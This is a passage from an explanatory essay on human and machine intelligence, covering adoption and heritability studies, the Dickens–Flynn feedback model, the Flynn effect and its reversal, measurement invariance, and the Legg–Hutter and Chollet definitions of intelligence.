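The researchers also rated the parents' education on a five-point scale. When the adoptive parents were at least two and a half steps above the biological parents, the adopted full brother scored 7.6 points higher than the brother raised at home. When they were at least two steps below, he scored 3.8 points lower. This reversal is hard to explain if the adopted brothers had simply been the more promising babies. But parental education explained only about one of the 4.4 points, and the rest could reflect other benefits of the adoptive homes or some difference between the boys the families gave up and those they kept.

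Larger differences between homes have produced larger gaps in IQ. Kendler and colleagues cite a French study of 32 children who were abandoned at birth by impoverished parents and adopted by upper-middle-class families. Their average IQ was 110.6, compared with 94.5 for 20 siblings who stayed with their biological mothers. The homes differed much more than in Sweden, though a sample this small gives only a rough idea of the effect.

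Early-childhood programmes try to provide some of the same advantages while children stay with their parents. In the 1960s, researchers in Ypsilanti, Michigan, randomly assigned poor children with low IQs to the Perry Preschool Project or to no preschool. Those who attended soon scored well above the others, but most of the IQ advantage disappeared within a few years. Starting in the 1970s, the Abecedarian Project in North Carolina provided full-day care from infancy until school age. Its participants still had an advantage of a few IQ points at 21.

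Abecedarian's lasting effect is unusual. In his lecture *What is g?* (2008), the economist William Dickens says that gains from preschool have mostly disappeared a few years after the programmes end. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob contrast this with ordinary schooling, whose effects are still detectable in old age. They suggest that extra schooling leads people into more demanding jobs, which help maintain the gain.

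### What heritability means

These findings do not necessarily conflict with evidence that IQ is highly heritable. *Solving the missing heritability problem* (Young, 2019) defines heritability as the fraction of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic inheritance. Variation is measured as variance, the square of the standard deviation, so IQ, with a standard deviation of 15, has a variance of 225. If its heritability is 60%, genetic differences between people account for 135 of those 225 units. This does not mean that 60 of a person's 100 IQ points come from their genes.

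Researchers traditionally estimate heritability by comparing twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose IQ correlates at 0.80 between identical twins and 0.50 between non-identical twins. The difference, 0.30, represents the half of the genetic contribution that non-identical twins don't share, so doubling it gives a heritability of 60%. Another 20% of the variation comes from non-genetic influences that make twins in the same family alike, since 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Experiences that the twins don't share, along with measurement error, account for the last 20%.

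*Genetics and intelligence differences* puts the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy, 40% in adolescence and 60% in adulthood. According to *Nonshared environment for cognitive traits*, the influence of the family home is substantial in childhood, declines in adolescence and disappears in adulthood.

A highly heritable trait can still respond to the environment, because heritability describes differences around the average, not the average itself. If cleaner air raised every child's performance by the equivalent of 5 IQ points, the children would differ from each other as much as before. The variance would stay at 225 and the heritability at 60%. Even a heritability of 100% would mean only that the current environmental differences in that population do not contribute to the variation.

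Adoption studies show that children's IQs can follow their biological parents' in rank even as the whole group's average rises. Kendler and colleagues describe an American study from the 1940s by Skodak and Skeels, who tested 100 adopted children at 13. The children's IQs correlated at 0.31 with those of their biological parents, and hardly at all with those of their adoptive parents. But the children averaged about 108, while the biological mothers who took a test averaged 85.7. Critics showed that the study had underestimated the mothers' IQs and probably lost track of more of the less able children, so the true gain was smaller.

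The Swedish brothers show the same thing. The adoptive parents' education correlated with IQ at only 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variance. An influence that explains so little of the variation can still change a boy's IQ by several points if he moves between very different homes.

Heritability also changes with the population. If better schools and health care for poor children halved the environmental part of the variance, from 90 units to 45, heritability would rise from 60% to 75%, even though the genes would have the same effects. Consistent with this, *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* describes higher heritability where more people have access to education, health care and good nutrition, and lower heritability among children from poorer families.

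### The dispute over the size of heritability

Researchers disagree about how heritable IQ is. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* puts it at 50 to 80%, based on studies of twins and adopted children. *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, used a figure of 60%. *Missing compared to what?*, a critical review, points to estimates close to 30% that geneticists had published 12 years before the book.

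Researchers have since become able to estimate heritability directly from DNA, by testing whether people who share more genetic variants also have more similar traits. Young describes how these estimates are lower than those from twin studies, a gap geneticists call "missing heritability". The twin estimates may be too high, because they rely on the assumption that identical twins do not experience more similar environments than non-identical twins. If they do, the estimates of genetic influence include some of the environment's effect. The DNA estimates could also be too low if they leave out rare variants.

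Whole-genome sequencing helps with rare variants, but Young warns that more data will not remove the methodological problems. One problem is that parents provide both their children's genes and their home environment. A variant may be common among high scorers because it influences the brain, or because parents who carry it tend to provide more books. Siblings have the same parents, but which of their parents' variants each one inherits is random. Comparing siblings therefore tests direct genetic effects better than comparing unrelated people does.

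Even if researchers agreed on the heritability of IQ, they would not know how far IQ can be raised. If heritability were 30% rather than 80%, existing differences in environment and measurement error would account for more of the variation in IQ between people. Neither figure can be used to predict the effect of an environment outside the existing range.

### How a small advantage can grow

In a simple model, heritability limits how much existing environmental differences can change IQ. If the environment accounts for 25% of the variance, an environment one standard deviation better than average raises IQ by 7.5 points (the square root of 0.25, multiplied by IQ's standard deviation of 15). A 15-point rise would need an environment two standard deviations better than average, which only about 1 person in 44 has. But in many countries, one generation has outscored the previous one by 9 to 20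 points (the Flynn effect), far too quickly for genetic change to explain.

*Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects* (Flynn and Dickens, 2001) resolves this paradox with a feedback loop. A child who begins with a small advantage, from genes or surroundings, does slightly better at school and gets encouragement. The child then studies more, reads for pleasure and moves into a higher class, all of which improve performance further. Genes have more influence over a lifetime because they are always present, while help from a good teacher or neighbour is usually temporary.

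Dickens's lecture writes the loop as two equations:

*M*ₜ = *aG* + *bE*ₜ

*E*ₜ = *cM*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

In the first, a person's measured ability *M* depends on their genetic endowment *G* and their environment *E*. In the second, the environment depends on the person's earlier ability and on outside influences *e*, such as a new teacher. The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* give the strength of each effect. Putting the second equation into the first gives:

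*M*ₜ = *aG* + *bcM*ₜ₋₁ + *be*ₜ

The product *bc* is the share of a gain that returns in the next round. Suppose that it is 0.5 and that something in a child's surroundings directly adds 3 IQ points:

| Round | Total gain if the influence continues | Total gain if it stops after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Eventually | 6.0 | 0 |

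The loop converges whenever *bc* is below 1, and it multiplies a lasting influence by 1/(1 − *bc*). At 0.5 the multiplier is 2, and at 0.9 it is 10. If *bc* were 1, a lasting influence would add another 3 points every round without limit, and above 1 the gains would accelerate. In both cases, a temporary influence would never fade. Since the gains from most preschool programmes do fade, *bc* appears to be below 1 in humans. Dickens also notes that a stable model implies that children tend to lose advantages that nobody maintains.

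The loop also explains how twin studies can make the environment look weak. Suppose that genes and short-lived environmental influences initially contribute equally to the variance in IQ, and that *bc* is 0.5. Genes act in the same direction in every round, so the loop doubles their effect, which quadruples the variance they contribute. The short-lived influences partly cancel out, so the loop increases their variance by only a third. Genes then account for 4 parts out of 5.33 of the variance, and a twin study would report a heritability of 75%. But the loop would still double the effect of a lasting environmental improvement.

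A change that affects a whole society may raise IQ even more, because other people are part of everyone's environment. When average ability rises, employers, friends and relatives expect more, and people improve again in response. Dickens and Flynn call this the social multiplier. If the rise in average ability adds a further 0.25 points for each point gained, the multiplier for a change that reaches everybody is 1/(1 − 0.75), or 4, compared with 2 for a change that reaches one person. They argue that modest initial causes could produce gains of 20 points in a generation this way. Critics objected that, if the model were right, people's scores should also have spread further apart over time. Dickens and Flynn answered that this need not happen, since the correlation between IQ and environment has not grown much.

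De Kort, Dolan and colleagues (2014), in *Can GE-Covariance Originating in Phenotype to Environment Transmission Account for the Flynn Effect?*, estimated the individual part of the loop from the IQs of 562 pairs of Dutch twins, who were tested up to four times between the ages of 5 and 12. They estimated that the loop multiplied the effect of a better environment by 1.57, which would mean a *bc* of about 0.36 in the simple equations above. However, a standard model without a loop fitted the data just as well, so the study gives a plausible size for the loop but does not prove that it exists.

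*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants linked to schooling or to intelligence, which people inherit largely at random, to estimate how each affects the other. Each extra year of education raised intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, and higher intelligence also led to more education. The method can go wrong if a variant affects intelligence other than through schooling. *Evocative effects on the early caregiving environment of genetic factors* describes how a young child's vocabulary or interest in books may change how parents respond, so that the child's traits help to shape the home.

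The loop could produce a general factor without a single underlying ability. In *What is g?*, an earlier draft paper with the same title as the lecture, Dickens (2007) compares mental tests with basketball. Tall people and people with good coordination both tend to play more, and anyone who plays a lot practises shooting, passing and dribbling together. Those skills end up correlated even if the physical traits behind them are not. In the same way, a child who is good at any mental skill may end up in environments that develop all of them. This resembles mutualism, except that the abilities help each other through schools, jobs and friends.

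Premise 4 of the argument for an intelligence explosion, that more intelligence makes it easier to gain still more, describes a loop of this kind. People seem to have a weak loop, which makes a gain somewhat larger and then levels off. For an explosion, each round would need to add at least as much as the one before.

### Repairing deficits and raising normal ability

The reliable ways to raise IQ mostly remove a disadvantage. Reducing lead exposure helps children whom lead would have harmed, iodised salt helps those whose diet lacks iodine, and longer compulsory schooling affects pupils who would have left early. The Swedish adoptees gained about 4 points, but their average of 97 was still slightly below the population mean. Premise 3, that deliberate work can raise intelligence, is therefore well supported for people with such disadvantages, at least as far as test scores measure intelligence.

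Removing lead and adding iodine can also raise IQ only so far, because once a child has no lead in their blood and enough iodine, there is nothing left to correct. Schooling and home life have no obvious limit, and the Swedish gains continued up to the adoptive homes with the best-educated parents. But no study has reported raising the adult IQs of healthy children who already had good schools and stable homes by, say, 30 points. The closest evidence is on university education. The estimate of 1.2 points a year would add about 5 points over a four-year degree if the gains accumulated, but the correction for measurement error makes even that doubtful.

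This asymmetry partly reflects what researchers have been able to study. Governments extend schooling for people who have little of it, and charities pay for preschools in poor districts, so natural experiments are much more common among disadvantaged people than among well-off people. Well-off children could also be capable of a large gain that no one has tested for.

The size of the feedback loop suggests that raising someone's IQ by 30 points would still be hard. With the Dutch multiplier of 1.57, it would take a lasting influence worth about 19 points before any feedback. Nobody has found an influence that large that works on healthy, well-schooled people.

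## Whether a rise in scores is a rise in intelligence

During the twentieth century, however, the average performance of whole populations on IQ tests rose by about 30 points. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. If it was a rise in intelligence, ordinary social change has made people far more intelligent than their great-grandparents, and premise 3, that deliberate work can raise intelligence, becomes much easier to believe.

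But scores can rise for other reasons. Suppose a girl gets ten more marks on an arithmetic test than she did last year. She may have become better at arithmetic, or she may have become more familiar with the test by practising the same kind of question or learning to guess when she runs out of time. Or the score may now measure something different. If the school now allows calculators, her marks partly depend on how well she uses one.

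IQ scores can rise because people's ability rose, because they became more familiar with the test, or because the scores came to measure something else. More than one of these can be true at once. Similar to test familiarity in people, an AI model's benchmark score can rise because its training data included the questions. Even if ability did rise, the gain may be in general ability or only in a particular skill.

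### The size of the Flynn effect

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people tested between 1909 and 2013. The original researchers had compared people who took the same or an equivalent test at different dates. Such comparisons reveal gains that ordinary IQ scores do not show, because test publishers reset the average to 100 from time to time.

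Scores rose on every kind of test, but by different amounts:

| Kind of test | Example | IQ points gained per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid (reasoning) | Continuing a series of numbers | 4.1 |
| Spatial | Recognising a rotated cube | 3.0 |
| Full-scale | A standard IQ test with several subtests | 2.8 |
| Crystallised (knowledge) | Defining words | 2.1 |

The pace also varied over time. Full-scale scores rose by 0.8 points per decade at the start of the century, 7.2 in the 1920s and early 1930s, 2.1 from 1935 to 1947, 3.0 from then until 1976, and 2.3 after that. Knowledge scores almost stopped rising after 1987, while reasoning scores kept rising by about 2 points per decade.

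A gain of 2.8 points per decade adds up to about 29 points between 1909 and 2013. By 2013 norms, the average person in 1909 would have an IQ of about 71, close to the traditional cutoff for intellectual disability. Most adults in 1909 ran households, farms and businesses without help, so that score can't be a fair description of them. Flynn argued in 1984 that the gains were too large to be real gains in intelligence. He later suggested that people had improved at one kind of abstract problem solving, and later still he and Dickens proposed the social multiplier.

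The effect also matters for individuals. Someone who scores 72 on a test with 20-year-old norms would score about 66 with current norms. Pietschnig and Voracek point out that in some countries an IQ score can affect whether a child gets special education or whether a court can impose a death sentence.

### Explanations for the rise

Researchers have proposed many causes, and Pietschnig and Voracek compared them with the pattern of gains. No single cause fits all of it:

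| Proposed cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| More and better schooling | Knowledge scores rose, and adults gained more than children on reasoning and spatial tests | Reasoning scores rose most, and even infants gained |
| Better nutrition and less disease | Malnutrition harms reasoning more than knowledge | Adults gained more than children, though both causes act early in life |
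| Less lead | May account for 4 to 5 points in the United States since the 1970s | Much of the rise came before most countries restricted lead |
| Modern technology | Screens and games may train visual reasoning | The fastest gains came before television, and scores in rural Kenya rose by about 1.8 points a year from 1984 to 1998 |
| Smaller families | Some Western studies link small families to higher scores | Since 1960, gains have been larger where fertility was higher |
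| Marriage between less closely related people | Greater genetic variety is linked to higher scores | Could explain at most about 3 points in 50 years |
| More guessing | Reasoning tests often use multiple choice | Gains began before such tests were common |

Guessing is the clearest example of test familiarity raising scores. Suppose a test has 60 questions with six possible answers each, and a man can solve 40 of them. If he leaves the rest blank, he scores 40. If he guesses the other 20, he will get about 3 right by luck. On a test with a standard deviation of 8 questions, that adds about 6 IQ points without any change in his ability. Studies that looked for guessing directly found that it contributed to the gains on both reasoning and knowledge tests, but substantial gains remained after the researchers corrected for it.

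The social multiplier also fits most of the pattern, but Pietschnig and Voracek knew of no direct test of it. They thought the best overall explanation was "life history speed", the theory that people in safer, healthier surroundings have fewer children, have them later and put more into developing their abilities. The theory combines nutrition, disease, schooling and family size. Because any of these may be present or absent in a given country, the theory can fit the erratic record, but it is also hard to refute.

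### The reversal

In several countries, the rise has stopped or reversed. One proposed genetic explanation is that less intelligent people have more children, which should lower average intelligence.

The best test of this idea comes from Norway, where nearly all young men used to take an ability test for military service. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), by Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 and records of who was related to whom. The average score rose among men born up to 1975 and fell among those born later.

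The records made it possible to compare brothers. A change in who has children can shift the national average, but it doesn't create a trend between brothers. For example, if half of all sons come from families whose sons average 105 and half from families whose sons average 95, the national average is 100. If the lower-scoring families' share of sons grows to 60%, the national average falls to 99, but brothers born ten years apart still score the same on average.

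Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, found that both the rise and the fall appear between brothers. These brothers draw their genes from the same two parents, so the cause must be a change in their environment. Low-scoring men also had fewer children than others, so their family sizes don't explain the fall. They do not identify which part of the environment was responsible.

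The Norwegian pattern may not hold everywhere. *Family-level intelligence and maternal health* describes several American studies in which the Flynn effect arises mainly between families, with families that started later scoring higher. The cause could still be environmental, because a later family may live in better conditions than an earlier one did.

The reversal has also occurred outside Norway. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries and an analysis that found them in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. In Finland, scores rose from 1988 to 1997 and then fell. But in German-speaking countries, scores on Raven's matrices stayed level between 2001 and 2011 and then rose again.

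Some skills can also improve while others decline. In Norway, the sharpest falls were in arithmetic and vocabulary. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that one team attributes these falls to people now calculating with digital tools and to some words in the vocabulary test being out of date. If young men practise mental arithmetic less, they have probably lost some skill at it, but lower scores on outdated words are not evidence of a weaker vocabulary.

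### Measurement invariance

Psychologists can formally check whether a score still means the same thing by testing for measurement invariance. A test has this property if it measures the same thing in the same way in two groups, so people of equal ability have the same chance of answering each question correctly, whichever group they are in.

For example, suppose two generations have the same verbal ability and take the same ten-question vocabulary test. On nine questions, half of each generation knows the answer. The tenth is on the meaning of "cholesterol". In the older generation, 30% know the word, while in the younger one 80% do, because they have seen it on food packets. The older generation averages 4.8 correct answers and the younger one 5.3. If the standard deviation is 2 questions, this one word makes the younger generation appear to have gained almost 4 IQ points.

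Ability is not directly visible, so researchers estimate it from the pattern across several subtests. In the usual model, a person's score *x* on a subtest is:

*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*

Here *η* is the person's level of the underlying ability, and the loading *λ* is how strongly the subtest score depends on that ability. The intercept *τ* is the expected score of someone whose *η* is zero, and *ε* is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If *λ* and *τ* are the same in both generations, any difference in their average scores comes from a difference in *η*.

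We can test whether a rise in scores comes from a rise in the underlying ability, because each subtest should then rise in proportion to its loading. Suppose three subtests have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the underlying ability rises by half a standard deviation, they should rise by 6, 4.5 and 3 IQ points. If the third rises by 12 points instead, the rise in ability explains only 3 of them, and the other 9 must come from something specific to that subtest, such as practice, guessing or a change in what people learn.

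Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this check to five sets of test results. Three were Dutch: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from earlier studies of the Flynn effect. Measurement invariance did not hold between generations. Some but not all subtests were biased by the same amount at every level of ability, as the "cholesterol" question would be if its advantage did not depend on ability.

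A rise in the abilities the tests were designed to measure therefore cannot explain all of the gains, but it may explain some of them, because a biased subtest can exaggerate a real improvement. Bias can also hide a real improvement. Pietschnig and Voracek note that outdated words make a vocabulary test harder for later generations, so knowledge may have improved more than the scores suggest. The Nordic review describes a recent Norwegian study which similarly found that changes in scores on the military test over time may reflect changes in the test's properties and in the abilities people specialise in.

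*Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* describes this kind of specialisation, in which younger generations get better at abstract reasoning and vocabulary but worse at rote calculation. An IQ score averages these changes, so it can rise or fall depending on which skills the test's publisher includes.

### Whether the gains reach general ability

If the general factor, g, had risen, the tests most closely related to it should have gained the most. Pietschnig and Voracek found the reverse, and concluded that the Flynn effect was not a rise in g. But they assumed that knowledge tests are the closest to g and reasoning tests the furthest from it. Many psychologists regard reasoning tests as very close to g, and if they are right, the same figures would suggest that g had risen. Better evidence comes from an earlier meta-analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and Henk van der Flier, which also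 found larger gains on tests less closely related to g. A few studies have found the opposite, so the question remains open, though most of the evidence is against a simple rise in g.

Researchers have asked the same question about schooling, which raises IQ by an estimated 1 to 5 points a year. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* followed 1,091 Scottish people born in 1936. Most of them had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all of them took a varied set of ten tests at about 70. The researchers compared three models, each of which allowed for the score at 11:

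1. Education raises g, and g raises the scores on all ten tests.
2. Education raises g and also raises some scores directly.
3. Education raises particular scores directly and does not affect g.

They compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. A lower value is better. The third model scored 19 points lower than the first and 10 lower than the second, and it was still the best of the three when the researchers varied the analysis.

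In this model, education improved scores on seven of the ten tests. The largest effect was on remembering a story, where each extra year of education added about 2 points on the IQ scale. The three tests on which scores didn't improve all involved holding digits, letters or positions in mind. In an earlier study of the same people, education was also unrelated to reaction time.

This is reasonable evidence that schooling mainly teaches particular skills, but it is weaker than the model comparison may suggest. All three models fitted the data well in absolute terms. The seven improved tests included a reasoning test similar to Raven's matrices, and a benefit across so many different tests is hard to distinguish from a small rise in g. The participants took the tests more than 50 years after most of them had left school, so an early effect on g could have disappeared. The researchers also had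 only one childhood test, which limits how well they could measure change in general ability.

### Training and fade-out

Brain training offers a more direct test of whether improving one ability improves others. Psychologists call it near transfer when practice on one task helps with a similar one, and far transfer when it helps with a very different one. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, is the most popular target because it is closely related to reasoning. If training strengthens working memory itself, reasoning should improve too.

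The Scottish study cites a 2013 review by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme, which concluded that training improves working memory and performance on closely related tasks but doesn't seem to improve reasoning or arithmetic. It also cites a more favourable review of training in older adults. Pietschnig and Voracek describe a similar lack of benefit from video games, in a study where expert players did no better on Raven's matrices than people who rarely played.

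If people learn methods suited to the task, they should show near transfer without far transfer. Someone who practises remembering long strings of digits may learn to group them into dates, so that 1, 9, 4, 5 becomes the year the Second World War ended. This makes digits much easier to remember but doesn't help with a puzzle about shapes. The person scores higher on a digit test because they have gained a real skill, but the score is now a weaker measure of their working memory in general.

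The absence of far transfer is also evidence about the rival explanations of g. According to process overlap theory, the same executive processes limit performance on many kinds of test, so strengthening them should improve performance on almost all tests. Its supporters could answer that training only teaches people to work around these processes and does not strengthen them. Mutualism predicts some transfer, but much of it might take years to develop, longer than a training study lasts.

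Early-childhood programmes raise a related problem, because most of their IQ gains fade. The gains can fade without the children losing what they have learned, because other children can catch up. For example, children from a programme might be able to answer 30 questions at age 5, when other children can answer 24, and both groups might be able to answer 60 by age 10. Every child has improved, but the programme's effect on IQ has gone from large to zero.

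Fade-out could happen because the early gain was only in particular skills. A test for four-year-olds includes tasks such as naming objects and following instructions, which a preschool can teach directly. A test for ten-year-olds depends more on reasoning and on what schools have taught everybody. A programme that improved only the earlier skills would raise the first score and not the second. But a general gain could also fade if nothing in the child's later surroundings maintained it. We cannot tell from fade-out alone which of these happened.

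A gain in scores can last without being general. In the Scottish study, the benefits of schooling were still present at age 70, but they seem to have been confined to particular skills.

### The value of particular skills

Some people object that it doesn't matter whether a gain extends to g. A child who learns to read can follow instructions on medicine, apply for jobs and study other subjects, while a small rise in g without literacy would make none of these possible. The Scottish researchers claim more modestly that better memory or reasoning may be an advantage in education, work and everyday life, whether or not g has changed.

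Specific abilities often add little to g in predicting school grades, but this evidence comes from comparing people who have nearly all learned to read and count. If everyone in a study can read, literacy cannot explain why some of them do better than others, even though they all depend on it. So g can be the best predictor of who does well even when a particular skill makes more difference to everyone's performance.

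A gain in particular skills is harder to extend to new problems, though. Better arithmetic, for example, helps with tasks that use arithmetic. If intelligence is the single quantity described in premise 1, then premise 3 requires more than gains in particular skills, and neither schooling nor training has clearly raised such a quantity.

Some researchers have looked for the Flynn effect outside test scores. Pietschnig and Voracek mention that the best chess players have become younger, that young bridge players now do better in tournaments, and that scientists publish more papers and inventors file more patents. Each of these could reflect greater intelligence, but chess players also have better books and more practice partners than they used to, and there are far more scientists.

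## Definitions of intelligence that apply to machines

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and people's scores can rise without their intelligence rising. Applying the concept of intelligence to machines requires a definition that does not depend on human tests. The best-known mathematical definition measures how much a system achieves across all the tasks a computer could generate. The main alternative measures how efficiently a system learns.

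### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be anything that acts, such as a program, an animal or a person. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Fair coins show exactly one head half the time, so a player who always guesses "one" does as well as possible. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

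The universal intelligence of an agent, written Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment. The sum, Σ, covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
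- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

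The weights strongly favour breadth. Suppose a chess program earns the full reward of 1 in a game that takes 20 bits to describe, and nothing anywhere else. Its score is 1/2²⁰, or about one millionth. A simple learner that earns 0.5 in one 10-bit environment scores 0.5/2¹⁰, 512 times as much. Real chess takes far more than 20 bits to describe, so Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue near the bottom, below a basic program that records which actions have earned reward and usually repeats the best one. Programs that remember more steps or plan further ahead rank higher still.

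AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It considers every possible environment, gives more weight to simple ones that fit what it has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it. Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. Much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information, and they suggested that people might not score much higher than some machine-learning programs.

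Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A practical test would have to estimate the score from a sample of environments. Legg and Veness worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that building one was not straightforward.

Legg and Hutter's definition ignores how an agent gets its results. A program that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would count as highly intelligent if the answers were good enough. The definition also leaves out how efficiently an agent uses computing power. Legg and Hutter argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain.

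### The choice of reference machine

Most of the criticism concerns the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a complexity of 100 bits or less. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way.

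A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to an imaginary computer, called the reference machine, which in effect fixes the language. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe on one machine might take 30 on another. The difference is limited, because a translator program of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for the other. A limited difference hardly matters for very long strings, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes it by a factor of about a million.

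Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of reference machine can distort the ranking of agents. For example, an environment could give an agent the maximum reward forever if it first presses the left button, and nothing forever if it first presses the right button. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight, every agent that starts with the left button scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the right button scores below 0.001, regardless of how they do in other environments. AIXI, built with an ordinary reference machine, would rank near the bottom if it happened to start with the right button.

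A more elaborate version can favour any chosen agent. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular rule, and never gives a reward again once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter proved that, with a suitable reference machine, any rule a computer can follow, even doing nothing, scores as close to the maximum as one wants. They concluded that this measure of intelligence is entirely subjective.

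Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose such a machine in good faith. Legg and Hutter had accepted in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but they expected only minor effects on highly capable agents if the machine was simple. This may well be true in practice, but it is hard to define "simple" or "natural" without favouring some machine from the start. One could require that a short program translate between the chosen machine and a standard one, but someone would still have to choose the standard one. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to avoid this choice by comparing how easily all the machines imitate one another, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution.

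Universal intelligence becomes a single number only after someone chooses how much weight to give each environment. Publishers of IQ tests make a similar choice when they decide which subtests to include, but human abilities correlate so strongly that their choice has little effect on who scores highest.

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

In 2019, a program called OpenAI Five beat some of the world's best players at the video game Dota 2. It had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, and it could only play a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

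*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill is not intelligence, because developers can raise a program's skill at a task by building in the necessary knowledge or supplying more training data. With unlimited data, a program could master any video game by storing a good response to every kind of situation, but it would learn nothing that helped with another game. Likewise, if an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution into a program, only the engineer has shown intelligence.

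Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the final test was from its training. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* × *θ* × Σ *p* × *D*/(*P* + *E*) ]

Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value one places on solving it. The sum covers every course of training that brings the system to that level, and *p* is the probability of each course. A system that learns the task only half the time therefore loses half its score on average.

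The other three quantities describe the task's solution, which Chollet treats as a computer program. *P*, the system's priors, is the share of the solution it has before training. *E* is the relevant new information it receives during training, relative to the solution's length. *D*, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution the system still has to work out, given its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all its training examples.

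Suppose two systems both reach the required skill on a task with a difficulty, *D*, of 0.4, and both begin with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The other learns more slowly and needs experience of 0.7, so its ratio is 0.4/(0.1 + 0.7), or 0.5. The first is twice as intelligent on this task, although both end up with the same skill. A chess program whose developers have built in the complete solution scores zero for chess, because *D* is zero.

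A rise in test scores can therefore mean different things under the two definitions. If a company trains the same kind of model on ten times as much data and the new model does better in many environments, its universal intelligence is higher. Under Chollet's definition, the new model is more intelligent only if it learns more than the old one from the same experience.

The definitions also differ over which tasks matter. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that did not favour any species. Chollet considers this a mistake, because intelligence always applies to some range of tasks, and human tasks are the only range that researchers can currently study meaningfully. He acknowledges that the values *ω* are subjective. To compare people and machines fairly, he proposes tests that require only the knowledge people seem to be born with, about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and basic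 geometry. He built ARC, a set of visual puzzles, on this principle.

Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that learning a skill efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around one class of abstract puzzle may only measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. This criticizes the test more than the formula, but researchers have to use the test in practice because nobody can calculate the formula exactly. Like universal intelligence, the formula relies on the lengths of shortest programs.

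Another difficulty concerns systems that have stopped learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines a related kind of efficiency in terms of the energy a system uses while it learns. The paper notes that a model has zero learning efficiency once its developers finish training it. It would be odd to conclude that the model has no intelligence, so the paper measures what a system has already learned separately from how efficiently it learns.

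In Chollet's scheme, the intelligent system is the training procedure, and the finished network is its product. This distinction suits a program that plays one game. It fits a language model less clearly, because the model can pick up the rule of a new puzzle from a few examples in a conversation after its training has ended. Whether such a model is an intelligent system or the product of one depends on which part of the process counts as learning.

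### The claim that general intelligence does not exist

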